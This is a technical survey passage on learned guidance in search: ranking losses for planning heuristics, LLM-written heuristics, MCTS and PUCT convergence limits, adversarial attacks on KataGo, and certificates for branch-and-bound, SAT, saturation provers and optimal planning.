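The ranking loss of Chrestien and colleagues compares each path state sᵢ with every other state sⱼ on OPEN at the moment when the search should select sᵢ:

Σ log(1 + exp(r)), with r = α(g(sᵢ) − g(sⱼ)) + β(h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ)).

Here r is the priority of sᵢ minus that of sⱼ, so it should be negative. The table shows both losses for the choice between A and B in greedy search, where the true remaining cost from A is 3.

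| h(A) | h(B) | Regression loss at A | Ranking loss for A and B | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 49 | 0.007 | 4 |

Each pair in the wrong order adds at least log 2, about 0.69, to the ranking loss. If the total loss for a training problem is below log 2, every pair in that problem is in the right order, though the ranking may still be wrong on a new problem.

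Chrestien and colleagues argue that ranking is also easier to learn because it has many correct answers. Regression has only one, h\*, whereas any increasing transformation of a perfect greedy ranking is also perfect. This is provable for greedy search but not for A*, where such a transformation can change the order of g + h. Having many correct answers does not prove that training finds one more easily, which they present as a conjecture.

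One argument for a ranking loss over regression concerns states off the solution path. Regression on path states alone can reach zero loss while the network gives low values to a million other states, which the search would then expand first. Adding those states to the training data would fix this, but regression needs the true cost to the goal from each one, and computing it means solving another search problem. The ranking loss only needs those states to be labeled as off the chosen path.

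Chrestien and colleagues also derive faster convergence for ranking, because n states form roughly n² pairs. The derivation treats the pairs as independent samples, although pairs that share a state are not independent. They describe the rates as only illustrative.

### Does ranking solve more problems?

*Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2016) compared the two kinds of training on planning-competition problems. Its learned heuristics build on FF, a standard heuristic that finds a rough plan by ignoring how actions undo earlier progress. They count the actions of each type in this plan, and the pairs of actions that affect each other, then combine the counts using learned weights. The table gives the number of problems solved.

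| Heuristic | Elevators (35) | Transport (35) | Parking (10) | No-mystery (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 14 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Regression | 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranking | 34 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

On Elevators, the root-mean-square error was 3.8 steps for regression and 419 for ranking, yet ranking solved more than twice as many problems. Garrett and colleagues measured the order with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A higher τ tended to go with more solved problems, except on No-mystery.

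No-mystery is a delivery domain with many dead ends. Greedy search with the learned ranking solved only two problems there, even though the ranking had a τ of 0.997. All the states used to compute τ lay on successful plans, so none was a dead end, and τ did not measure whether the heuristic could recognise one.

Chrestien and colleagues trained neural networks with both losses on eight types of problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in five test sets by networks trained with the ranking loss designed for each search.

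| Test set | A*, ranking | A*, regression | Greedy, ranking | Greedy, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 91 | 36 | 85 | 76 |
| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 76 | 51 | 71 | 51 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 49 | 32 | 48 | 34 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 | 39 | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Ferry | 98 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

They write that ranking was always better, but in greedy search it merely tied with regression on some of the easier problems. With a ranking loss that compared only states on the solution path, A* solved 59% of the six-box Sokoban levels, so most of the rise from 51% to 76% depended on states off the path. On Elevators, the path-only version reached 75%, and most of the gain came from ranking itself.

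The Sokoban networks trained on three-box levels. On new three-box levels, A* with the ranking loss expanded about 14 states for solutions of about 13 moves, which is close to the minimum. On seven-box levels, it solved 55% and expanded about 640 states for solutions of about 32 moves.

### Fewer pairs and more informative ones

The number of pairs in this ranking loss grows with the square of the solution length. Hao and colleagues reduce it by also requiring each state on the solution path to rank ahead of its parent. The parent already ranked ahead of everything else on OPEN, so the new state does too, and the loss only has to compare it with its parent and siblings. For a 50-move solution with four successors per state, this reduces the number of pairs from 3,825 to 200.

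The network takes two states and predicts which should be expanded first. The last layer is linear in the difference between the two states' internal representations, so the comparison reduces to one number per state. The search can then evaluate each state once and sort OPEN as usual.

On 900 problems from the 2023 planning competition, greedy search solved 345 with a graph neural network trained by regression, 389 with one trained using Chrestien and colleagues' loss function, and 421 with one trained by the new method. With an older network, the numbers were 233, 111 and 307. Chrestien and colleagues' loss function did worse than regression on the older network partly because training on so many pairs was slow and failed to converge for two of the ten problem types. Greedy search with the FF heuristic solved 430. Search with the best learned ranking generally expanded fewer states than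 search with FF, but each evaluation took much longer.

Faster features made a larger difference than ranking. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the neural network with a linear formula that counts local patterns in a graph of the problem's objects and facts. On the same competition problems, greedy search solved 502 with the formula trained to estimate costs and 520 with it trained to rank. LAMA, the conventional planner from the previous section, solved 557. On problems with numerical quantities, search with the linear formula solved 66 more when the formula was trained to rank rather than to estimate costs, but the same change gained only 7 with a neural network.

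All these ranking losses compare path states with their siblings but not with the siblings' descendants, because a perfect search never generates those. If a sibling is wrongly ranked ahead of the path state, the search can reach states whose order training did not constrain. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Generation and Feature Selection in Learning for Planning*, partly address this by also training on states that A* had already expanded while producing the training solutions.

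Suppose a path state is 4 steps from the goal and the admissible estimate for another state is 5. The other state must be at least 5 steps away, so it should rank behind the path state, and its exact distance need not be computed. Another rule uses the order in which A* expanded the states. Its proof assumes that a state expanded earlier had an f-value no higher than that of a state expanded later, which holds for a consistent heuristic but can fail for one that is only admissible.

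These rules produced about ten times as much training data on average. The extra data increased the number of problems solved when the researchers also removed duplicate features but kept any that other features depended on. Cruder ways of removing features often made results worse.

### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can write the ranking as a program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked several models for Python functions that estimate the distance to the goal. For each type of problem, they requested 25 functions with the same prompt, ran greedy search with each on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. They told the models in the prompt that the heuristic did not need to be admissible.

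The function they selected for Blocksworld adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. This can overestimate the number of moves, but it tends to rank tidier arrangements first. The table gives results on 720 test problems, many far larger than the training problems.

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Python | 243 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
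| Learned from graph features | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The result is notable because the Python planner is much slower than the C++ one. DeepSeek R1's functions solved 70 of 90 problems in Spanner, where each standard heuristic solved 30, but only 4 of 90 in Floortile, where FF solved 10 in the same planner. All the experiments cost about $7 in model fees.

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used language models to develop heuristics that work on any planning problem. The models repeatedly rewrote C++ heuristics, and a program scored each version by how many of 100 training problems it solved and how quickly. The program kept the best version for each combination of speed and accuracy, so fast, rough heuristics did not compete with slow, precise ones. On eight types of problem absent from training,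 the best result solved more problems than the strongest hand-written heuristic they tested. Runs that started from a heuristic containing almost no information did better than those that started from the FF heuristic.

### What greedy search still guarantees

Greedy search guided by a learned state ranking is sound, as it is with any learned order of expansion, and it is complete on a finite graph with duplicate detection. Chen and colleagues contrast this with following a learned policy without search, which may never reach a goal. Chen and Thiébaux (2024) point out in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* that greedy search must still see every reachable state before it can report that a problem has no solution.

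Code written by a language model must also return an answer for every state and must not return infinity for a solvable one. Corrêa and colleagues included the second condition in their prompt, but a prompt cannot guarantee that the code meets it. The Spanner function avoids the problem by adding a large finite number, rather than infinity, when too few spanners remain.

Greedy search doesn't bound the cost of the path it returns. If a ranking puts B ahead of A, the search returns the path through B, regardless of how much the last step of that path costs. In experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, plans found with FF never exceeded 800 steps, while some found with DeepSeek R1's functions for Miconic, an elevator planning problem, had up to 1,500.

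An imperfect ranking also gives no useful bound on the number of states the search expands. Suppose one wrong sibling leads into a binary tree 20 levels deep, and the ranking places every state in that tree ahead of the correct path. The search then expands about two million states before it returns to the path. On a finite graph, the only general limit is the total number of states.

### Using an imperfect ranking safely

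A learned ranking may not be perfect on a new problem. A perfect ranking leads straight to an optimal solution, and an optimal solution can be turned into a perfect ranking by placing its states first, in order. Chrestien and colleagues conclude that computing a perfect ranking is as hard as solving the problem. Training can therefore at best find a ranking that works well on problems similar to the training problems.

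A search without detours does not prove that the ranking was perfect either. On the four-state graph, when the ranking favors B, the search expands only S and B. Both are on the path it returns, but that path costs 5, while the optimal path costs 4.

Focal search can use a ranking and still guarantee a cost of at most w·C\*, because the bound comes from a separate admissible heuristic. The ranking has to compare states from different parts of the search. *Graph Neural Network Based Action Ranking for Planning* (Mangannavar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that ranking the actions within a single state is easier and needs only local consistency. However, an action ranking alone does not determine which state on OPEN to expand next.

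## Monte Carlo tree search with learned values and policy priors

The searches described so far return a whole path to a goal. In a game the opponent chooses every second move, so a program needs a good next move instead of a fixed path. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates how good each move is by simulating many continuations and averaging their results. The Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero combine MCTS with neural networks. Plain MCTS guarantees that its estimates approach the true values as the number of simulations grows. Adding the networks removes some of the conditions this guarantee depends on, and even where the conditions hold, the number of simulations needed can be too large to run.

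### Four steps and the UCT rule

MCTS builds a tree of positions below the current one by repeating four steps.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program picks one move after another by a fixed rule until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays the game from there to the end with random moves and records the result, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
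4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, counted from the side of the player who made the move.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed the best-known selection rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), in 2006. Let N be the number of visits to a position, n(a) the number of times the search has chosen move a there, and Q(a) the average result of those visits. UCT selects the move with the highest

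Q(a) + c·√(log N / n(a)).

The second term is a bonus that favors moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, move A averages 0.6 after 80 of them, and move B averages 0.5 after 20. With c = √2, the bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so UCT selects B, although A has the better average.

If the search stopped choosing a move, n(a) would stay fixed while log N kept growing, and the move's bonus would eventually outweigh any difference in the averages. UCT therefore keeps trying every move. At nodes just above the leaves of a finite tree, the averages approach the true results, and a growing share of the visits goes to the best move. The average one level higher then approaches the value of best play, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

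Turning this into a proof is harder than it looks. UCT's bonus comes from the theory of slot machines with fixed, independent payouts. Inside a tree, the payout of a move changes as the search improves its choices further down. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the 2006 proof relies on an independence that does not hold. They replaced the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to N^¼/√n(a) and proved a bound for problems with one decision-maker and predictable moves. If the search looks H steps ahead and runs n simulations, then

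|expected estimate − true value| ≤ γ^H·ε₀ + O(1/√n).

Here γ < 1 is the per-step discount factor for rewards, and ε₀ is the largest error in the value estimates used at depth H. More simulations reduce only the second term, and halving it takes about four times as many. With γ = 0.99 and H = 20, up to 82% of ε₀ can still reach the root under the bound.

The original paper had stated a faster rate, of order (log n)/n. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, shows that a much simpler method does reach it by treating each complete plan as one slot machine. But the method has to try every plan at least once. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰ plans (about 10¹⁵), so the faster rate has no practical use.

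### What AlphaZero changes

AlphaZero skips the random playouts. A network estimates the value of each new position, and the search backs up this estimate instead of a real result. The network also gives every move a prior probability π(a), and the selection rule, called PUCT, picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c·π(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)).

In the example with 100 visits, if c = 2 and the priors are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the PUCT scores are 0.82 for A and 0.60 for B. PUCT therefore selects A, whereas UCT selected B. With equal priors, PUCT would also have selected B.

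PUCT resembles an earlier rule that has a proof. However, Weichart (2025) notes in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that nobody has published a complete proof for PUCT itself. Each change removes a premise of the convergence argument. The last row of the table concerns MuZero, a later program that also learns the rules of the game.

| Change | Premise it removes | Does expanding a whole finite tree restore it? |
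|---|---|---|
| Learned value instead of a playout | The results at the leaves come from real games | Yes |
| Prior π(a) | The search tries every move again and again | Only if every prior is above 0 |
| Bonus that shrinks as 1/n(a) | The bonus has the form used in the proof | For the limit, yes, but without a proven rate |
| Learned rules | Simulated moves do what real moves do | No |

If the search uses the true rules and every prior is positive, PUCT eventually reaches every terminal state of a finite tree. Each learned estimate then counts only once in an average otherwise made up of real results, so its weight shrinks towards zero. A move worse than the best by Δ receives about c·π(a)·√N/Δ of the N visits to its parent node, and this share also shrinks towards zero as N grows. The averages therefore approach the true values.

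A low prior can delay the search's first try of a move for a long time. If a move has π = 0.001, c is 2, and the move's starting value is 0.5 below the best average, the search first tries it after roughly 62,500 visits to the position. If the prior is exactly 0, the bonus is always 0 and the search may never try the move.

When the rules are learned, even the ends of the tree are predictions. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that such a search converges to the best plan according to the learned model, and that this plan can be arbitrarily bad wherever the model is wrong.

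Go has about 10¹⁷² positions, so the search can't reach the limit, and its behavior while most of the tree is unexplored matters more.

### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) uses a small artificial problem, designed to mislead UCT, to show how bad this behaviour can be. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the 2007 proof and extends it to AlphaZero's selection rule.

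The D-chain problem is a sequence of D decisions, each between stopping and continuing. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last. With D = 20, these rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on. Continuing at every decision, including the last, gives the highest reward, 1.

Until the search has reached the end once, continuing has always paid at least 1/D less on average than stopping at once. The search continues only when the bonus makes up the difference. Let m_d be the number of visits to the position after d continuations, counted just before the search first reaches the end. With equal priors, and with c now standing for the constant times the prior of ½, the rule requires

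m_(d−1) ≥ (m_d / (cD))².

For c = 2 and D = 20, the divisor is 40, so once a position has more than 1,600 visits, the inequality requires the position before it to have even more. The search also visits each position at least twice as often as the next one, which gives at least 4,096 visits at depth 8. The inequality then requires about 10,500 visits at depth 7, 69,000 at depth 6, 3 million at depth 5 and 5.4 billion at depth 4.

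Orseau and Munos summarise the whole chain in one formula for the number of simulations T before the search first finds the best reward:

T ≥ 2^(2^k), with k = D − 1 − 2·log₂(cD), rounded down.

For c = 2 and D = 20, k is 8 and T is at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸, which does not follow from its formula, but both numbers are too large to reach in practice. A complete binary tree of depth 20 has only about 2.1 million nodes, and breadth-first search, or Levin tree search with a uniform policy, could search them all in seconds.

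Standard UCT does even worse, with a bound that is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the chain's length. At depth 18, the bound already exceeds e raised to the power of six trillion. A bonus that matches, up to constants, the form Shah, Xie and Xu proved convergent gives 2²⁵⁶ at depth 30. This does not contradict their theorem, because the constant hidden in O(1/√n) may depend on the depth.

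### Why practice looks better

The result for AlphaZero's rule assumes equal priors, averages of true rewards only, and a search that keeps revisiting positions where the game is already over. A trained program usually meets none of these assumptions.

The last one matters most on the D-chain. A search that never visits a finished position twice would stop once at each of the 20 decisions and reach the end on its 21st simulation. Orseau and Munos say that their bound does not apply to such programs, and they suggest replacing the finished positions with endless subtrees, where this remedy would not help.

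A good prior helps too. If the network gave continuing a probability of 0.9 at every step, the same argument would yield no useful bound at depth 20. A good value network could assign high values to the later positions before the search had reached the end. Both benefits depend on good training, and a prior of 0.1 for continuing would make the trap harder to escape.

Most real problems are also easier than the D-chain. Coquelin and Munos mention the belief that UCT adapts to the smoothness of a tree, meaning how similar the values of leaves in the same branch are. In a smooth tree, a few samples from a branch are a good guide to its best outcome, whereas on the D-chain they make the branch with the best outcome look worse than the alternative.

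Coquelin and Munos analyse a version of UCT that protects against the worst case by using much larger bonuses near the root. Its total loss compared with perfect play grows at most as (1 + √2)^D·√n, up to logarithmic and smaller terms. For D = 20, the first factor is about 45 million. However, this version no longer benefits from easy trees. Even if every leaf of one branch had reward 0 and every leaf of the other had reward 1, it would divide its visits almost evenly between them for a time exponential in D. Their preferred algorithm cuts off bad branches early, but the user must specify in advance how smooth the tree is.

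Another line of work explains why PUCT's formula makes sense at all. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that its visits track the solution of an optimisation problem. The solution is the distribution y over moves that maximises

Σ Q(a)·y(a) − λ·KL(π, y), with λ = c·√N / (N + number of moves).

KL measures how far y is from the prior π. The search balances high average values against staying close to the network's policy, and λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

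Suppose the better of two moves has an average of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1, while the other has an average of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9. If c = 2 and the averages stay fixed, the solution gives the better move 17% of the visits at N = 100, 82% at N = 10,000 and 98% at N = 1,000,000. So the effect of a bad prior gradually fades with more search, provided the averages are right. Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of the visit counts, and it did better than the original, especially with few simulations.

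Weichart starts from a bandit rule with a proven bound and derives where the prior belongs in it. For UCT this gives the bonus c·√(π(a)·log N / (1 + n(a))). Rules that also account for the variance of a move's results matched or beat their counterparts, including PUCT, on several benchmarks without extra computation. These rules have a clearer derivation than PUCT, but the proofs behind them assume bandits with fixed payout distributions, the same gap that Shah, Xie and Xu found in the theory of UCT.

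### Search does not cure a wrong value network

Most of these replies rely on the learned values being roughly right. Experiments with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, show the effect of badly wrong values in one kind of position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, a new attacker exploited a deeper flaw by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

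The attacker loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often reversed this estimate only one move before the capture. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

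More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. KataGo measures search in visits, which correspond to simulations, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The attacker still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The leaf errors in the theorem of Shah, Xie and Xu may explain this. Every simulation that ends before the capture backs up an estimate from the same network, whose errors on these positions all go in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove them, as it would if they were independent. The average shifts only if enough simulations reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

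KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The new networks beat the old attacker almost every time, but attackers won again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch. The table also includes a result from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same project by the research organisation FAR.AI.

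| Network attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100 | Wang and colleagues |
| | 4,096 | 95.7 | |
| | 1,000,000 | 82 | |
| | 10,000,000 | 72 | |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47 | Wang and colleagues |
| | 100,000 | 17.5 | |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | *Beyond the Board* |
| | 65,536 | 27 | |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | Tseng and colleagues |
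| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | Tseng and colleagues |

Each network faced its own attacker, and the attackers were trained with different amounts of compute, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The difference between 82% and 72% could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from 50 games.

More search reduced some weaknesses more than others. An attacker trained against the nine-round defender, without seeing the earlier rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found another kind of flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot legally recapture in time. An attack exploiting this flaw won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it also weakened with more search.

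The defenders learned to beat every attack they had trained against, but new variants of the ring attack still beat them. Wu explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large and that an attacker's choice among them is partly arbitrary. These variants look almost the same to a human. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is at fault, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

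KataGo's public training run has moved to transformer models since these tests, according to its training site as of September 2026. The earlier result with a vision transformer is a reason to doubt that this change alone removes the flaw, although that network was weaker than KataGo. The attack still circulates among players. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Ke Jie, a Go professional with eight world titles, said in an August 2026 livestream that today's best programs lose to deliberately foolish-looking play, even with a nine-stone advantage. His claim does not come from a controlled test, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues measured.

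### Searches that prove a result

An average of estimates never becomes a proof, however many simulations go into it. MCTS-Solver, an extension of MCTS from 2008, keeps proven results separate from averages. When a simulation reaches a position where the game is over, the program marks that position as a proven win or loss. It then passes the marks upwards by two rules:

- A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent.
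- It is a proven loss if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent.

The search no longer visits proven positions. Everywhere else it selects moves as before, so a learned value or prior can still guide it.

Network errors cannot produce a false proof, because the marks depend only on the rules of the game. On a finite game tree without draws, the search is also complete. Every unproven position in the tree has at least one unproven move, so each simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet expanded or marked. The search therefore needs at most one simulation per position in the tree. This holds even if the only winning move has a prior of 0, as long as the program chooses among the unproven moves. Closing finished positions also defeats the D-chain.

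The length of the proof depends heavily on the learned guidance. To prove a win, the program needs only one winning move at each of the winner's turns, but it must answer every possible reply by the opponent. In a game with ten legal moves at each turn and five turns for each player, the complete tree has 10¹⁰ lines of play, but a proof covers only 10⁵ of them if the guidance always ranks a winning move first.

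The move that looks strongest is not always the easiest to prove winning. Suppose one winning move allows the opponent 20 replies at each of the next five turns, while another leaves only one legal reply each time. Both moves win, so a network trained to predict the winner should rate them equally. But the first proof has to cover 3.2 million lines and the second only one. Proof cost networks, proposed in 2022, are instead trained to estimate how much more search a proof will need, and the solver first tries the move with the lowest estimate.

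A bad estimate of how much work a proof will take slows the solver, possibly so much that it can't finish in practice, but the solver still has to check every reply before it marks a win. Even with learned guidance, such a proof is infeasible today for a game as large as Go on a full board, so KataGo has to rely on averaged evaluations. AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs, can combine learned guidance with certainty because a proof checker verifies every finished proof.

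## Exact solvers, theorem provers and checkable certificates

Like AlphaProof, exact solvers and older theorem provers use guidance only to choose what to try next. Fixed rules determine which conclusions are allowed, so a network can replace hand-written guidance without making the results incorrect. Some of these programs also produce a certificate, which is data that an independent program can use to check the result.

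### Learned branching

Branch and bound is the standard exact method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first solves a relaxation, a version of the problem that also allows fractions. Allowing more solutions cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxation's optimum is a lower bound on the original problem's optimum. If a variable that must be a whole number comes out as 2.5, the solver can branch on it by creating two subproblems, one where the variable is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3.

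The solver treats each subproblem the same way. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*, discussed below, lists three reasons for closing a subproblem: its relaxation has no solution, its relaxed solution already satisfies the integer constraints, or its lower bound shows that it cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

No whole number lies between 2 and 3, so branching never discards a permitted solution. The closing rules discard only subproblems that cannot beat the best solution found so far. So at every moment, either the solver has found an optimal solution or an open subproblem contains one. When no open subproblems remain, the best solution found is optimal. If every whole-number variable has a finite range, the tree is finite and the search ends. This argument holds whichever fractional variable the solver branches on.

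Suppose three roads join villages A, B and C in a triangle, and each road needs a fire station at one end or the other. Stations in A, B and C cost 4, 5 and 7. The relaxed solution has half a station in each village and costs 8. If the solver branches on A, the cheapest solution with a station there adds one in B and costs 9. Without a station in A, both B and C need one, which costs 12. The optimum is therefore 9, and branching on B or C first gives the same answer.

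The branching order can still greatly change the amount of work. Suppose we add 20 yes-or-no choices that cost nothing and that the relaxation always leaves at ½. A solver that branches on A first needs 43 subproblems, 3 for A (counting the original problem) and 40 to settle the free choices in the cheaper half. A solver that settles the free choices first gets a lower bound of 8 for each of their 2²⁰ combinations. It must then branch on a village in every one of them, and needs about 4.2 million subproblems to find the same optimum.

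Variable selection affects the speed of branch and bound more than any other heuristic, according to *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025). Strong branching, a classic rule, solves the relaxations that each candidate variable would produce and picks the variable that raises the lower bounds most. This usually gives small trees, but solving the relaxations takes a lot of time. In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gasse and colleagues trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. The network's input is a graph that links each variable to the constraints it appears in. They trained it to reproduce the rule's choices, which they considered easier than predicting its scores or full ranking.

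*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the effects of its choices and uses those predictions to plan. The real solver still solves every relaxation and applies the closing rules, so a wrong prediction can only lead to a bad choice of branching variable.

The solver would lose this guarantee if it used a learned rule to close subproblems. If a network wrongly predicted a cost of 13 for the subproblem with a station in A, and the solver closed that subproblem as a result, the solver would return the solution of cost 12 even if that subproblem contained a better one.

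### SAT solvers and proof logs

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. It guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values that forces, and repeats these steps until it satisfies every clause or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it.

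For example, a formula might consist of the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If the solver guesses that x is false, the first clause forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the solver learns the clause "x". With x true, the other two clauses contradict each other, and the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. If it had first guessed that y is false, it would have learned "y" and reached the same result.

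Every learned clause follows from the original ones, so no order of guesses can produce a wrong answer. The search also ends under any order, unless the solver restarts and deletes learned clauses so often that it keeps repeating the same work.

If the formula is satisfiable, the assignment is the certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and check each clause. If it is unsatisfiable, the solver writes its learned clauses to a proof log. A separate program then checks each clause by assuming that it is false and following the forced values to a contradiction. In the example, the log contains the clause "x" followed by the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The check does not depend on why the solver guessed x first, so a neural network could make such choices, and bad ones would only make the log longer.

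*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAT competitions require proof logs and that the programs that check them have been formally verified.

### Fairness in saturation provers

Saturation provers such as E and Vampire prove a conjecture by adding its negation to the axioms and deriving consequences until they reach a contradiction. They repeatedly pick a clause from a waiting list, combine it with all the clauses picked earlier, and add the results to the list. Each result follows by a sound rule, so using a learned score to pick clauses cannot produce an invalid proof.

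However, it can make the prover incomplete, because there may be infinitely many consequences to derive. Suppose the axioms state that 0 is a number and that the successor of any number is a number, and the waiting list also contains the contradictory clauses "q" and "not q". If the score always ranks statements about numbers first, the prover keeps deriving that 1, 2, 3 and so on are numbers and never picks q. A search can get stuck on the infinite chain in the second section in the same way.

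Completeness requires fairness, which means that no clause waits forever unless the prover can show it is redundant. Picking the oldest clause a fixed share of the time is enough. For example, if every tenth pick takes the oldest waiting clause, a clause with m others ahead of it waits at most 10·(m + 1) picks, because new clauses join the queue behind it. The prover therefore eventually picks every clause that a proof needs, however the network ranks it. Picking the smallest clause at regular intervals also works if there are only finitely many different clauses of each size.

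The delay can still make a proof unreachable in practice. If each pick adds 100 clauses, a clause that appears after t picks may have about 100·t others ahead of it, and the prover may need about 1,000·t picks before an oldest-first pick reaches it. That factor of 1,000 applies again at each further step of the proof, so a chain of five steps that the network ranks badly could take around 10¹⁵ picks.

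### Checking a plan and checking that it is optimal

A plan is a certificate of its own validity and cost, because a validator can replay it and add up the costs in one pass, however long the search took. But replaying a plan cannot show that it is optimal, which requires a proof that no other plan costs less. A report that a problem has no solution needs a similar proof.

The optimality theorem for A* does not guarantee that a particular answer is optimal, because the program that runs A* may contain a bug. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) describes how organisers of planning competitions have dealt with this by computing optimal plans in advance with specialised solvers or proving lower bounds by hand. Neither method works for arbitrary new problems.

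Mugdan and colleagues tested two kinds of certificate. For one, they add a cost limit just below the claimed optimum and prove that the limited problem has no solution. This reuses existing methods but can take exponentially longer than the original search. In their example, a planner must switch on *n* lights with *n* switches. A* with the LM-cut heuristic, which is perfect here, needs *n* expansions. For 20 lights, the proof for the limited problem needs more than a million expansions.

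The second kind builds up lower bounds from the original search. On the four-state graph from the first section, A* can finish after expanding only S and A. The only step from A leads to the goal and costs 3, so the remaining cost from A is at least 3. The heuristic gives a lower bound of 2 for B, which the search has not expanded. The cost from S is therefore at least the smaller of 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, which is 4. A plan of cost 4 exists, so it is optimal. But the checker needs a proof that the remaining cost from B is at least 2, and the heuristic has to supply it.

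The table gives results for this second kind of certificate on 1,827 planning problems. Blind search uses h = 0, and h^max is a simple admissible heuristic. The planners had 30 minutes to find a plan and write the certificate, and the checker had four hours.

| Search | Solved without certificate | Certificate written | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| h^max | 793 | 652 | 558 |

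Writing certificates made the search about ten times slower on average. The checker found no wrong answers, and every failure came from running out of time or memory. The search with h^max solved more problems but had fewer verified answers, because it needs a separate proof for every state its heuristic lets it leave unexpanded.

Dold and colleagues use a more general certificate, based on a property of pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it. To prove that no plan costs less than a bound, the certificate shows three things:

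- The start state with cost 0 has the property.
- Every legal action preserves it.
- No goal with a cost below the bound has it.

On the four-state graph with a bound of 4, a suitable property allows S at any cost, A at cost 1 or more, B at 2 or more and G at 4 or more. The steps from S lead to A at 1 or more and to B at 2 or more. The step from A leads to G at 4 or more, and the step from B leads to G at 5 or more. Every step therefore preserves the property, so no path can reach the goal for less than 4.

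They write the property and its proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints, inequalities between weighted sums of 0/1 variables, so that the existing checker VeriPB can verify them. They prove that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided the heuristic's values can be proved with equally small overhead. They show how to prove these values for h^max and pattern databases. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a library of proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle, formalises the paper with the help of AI models.

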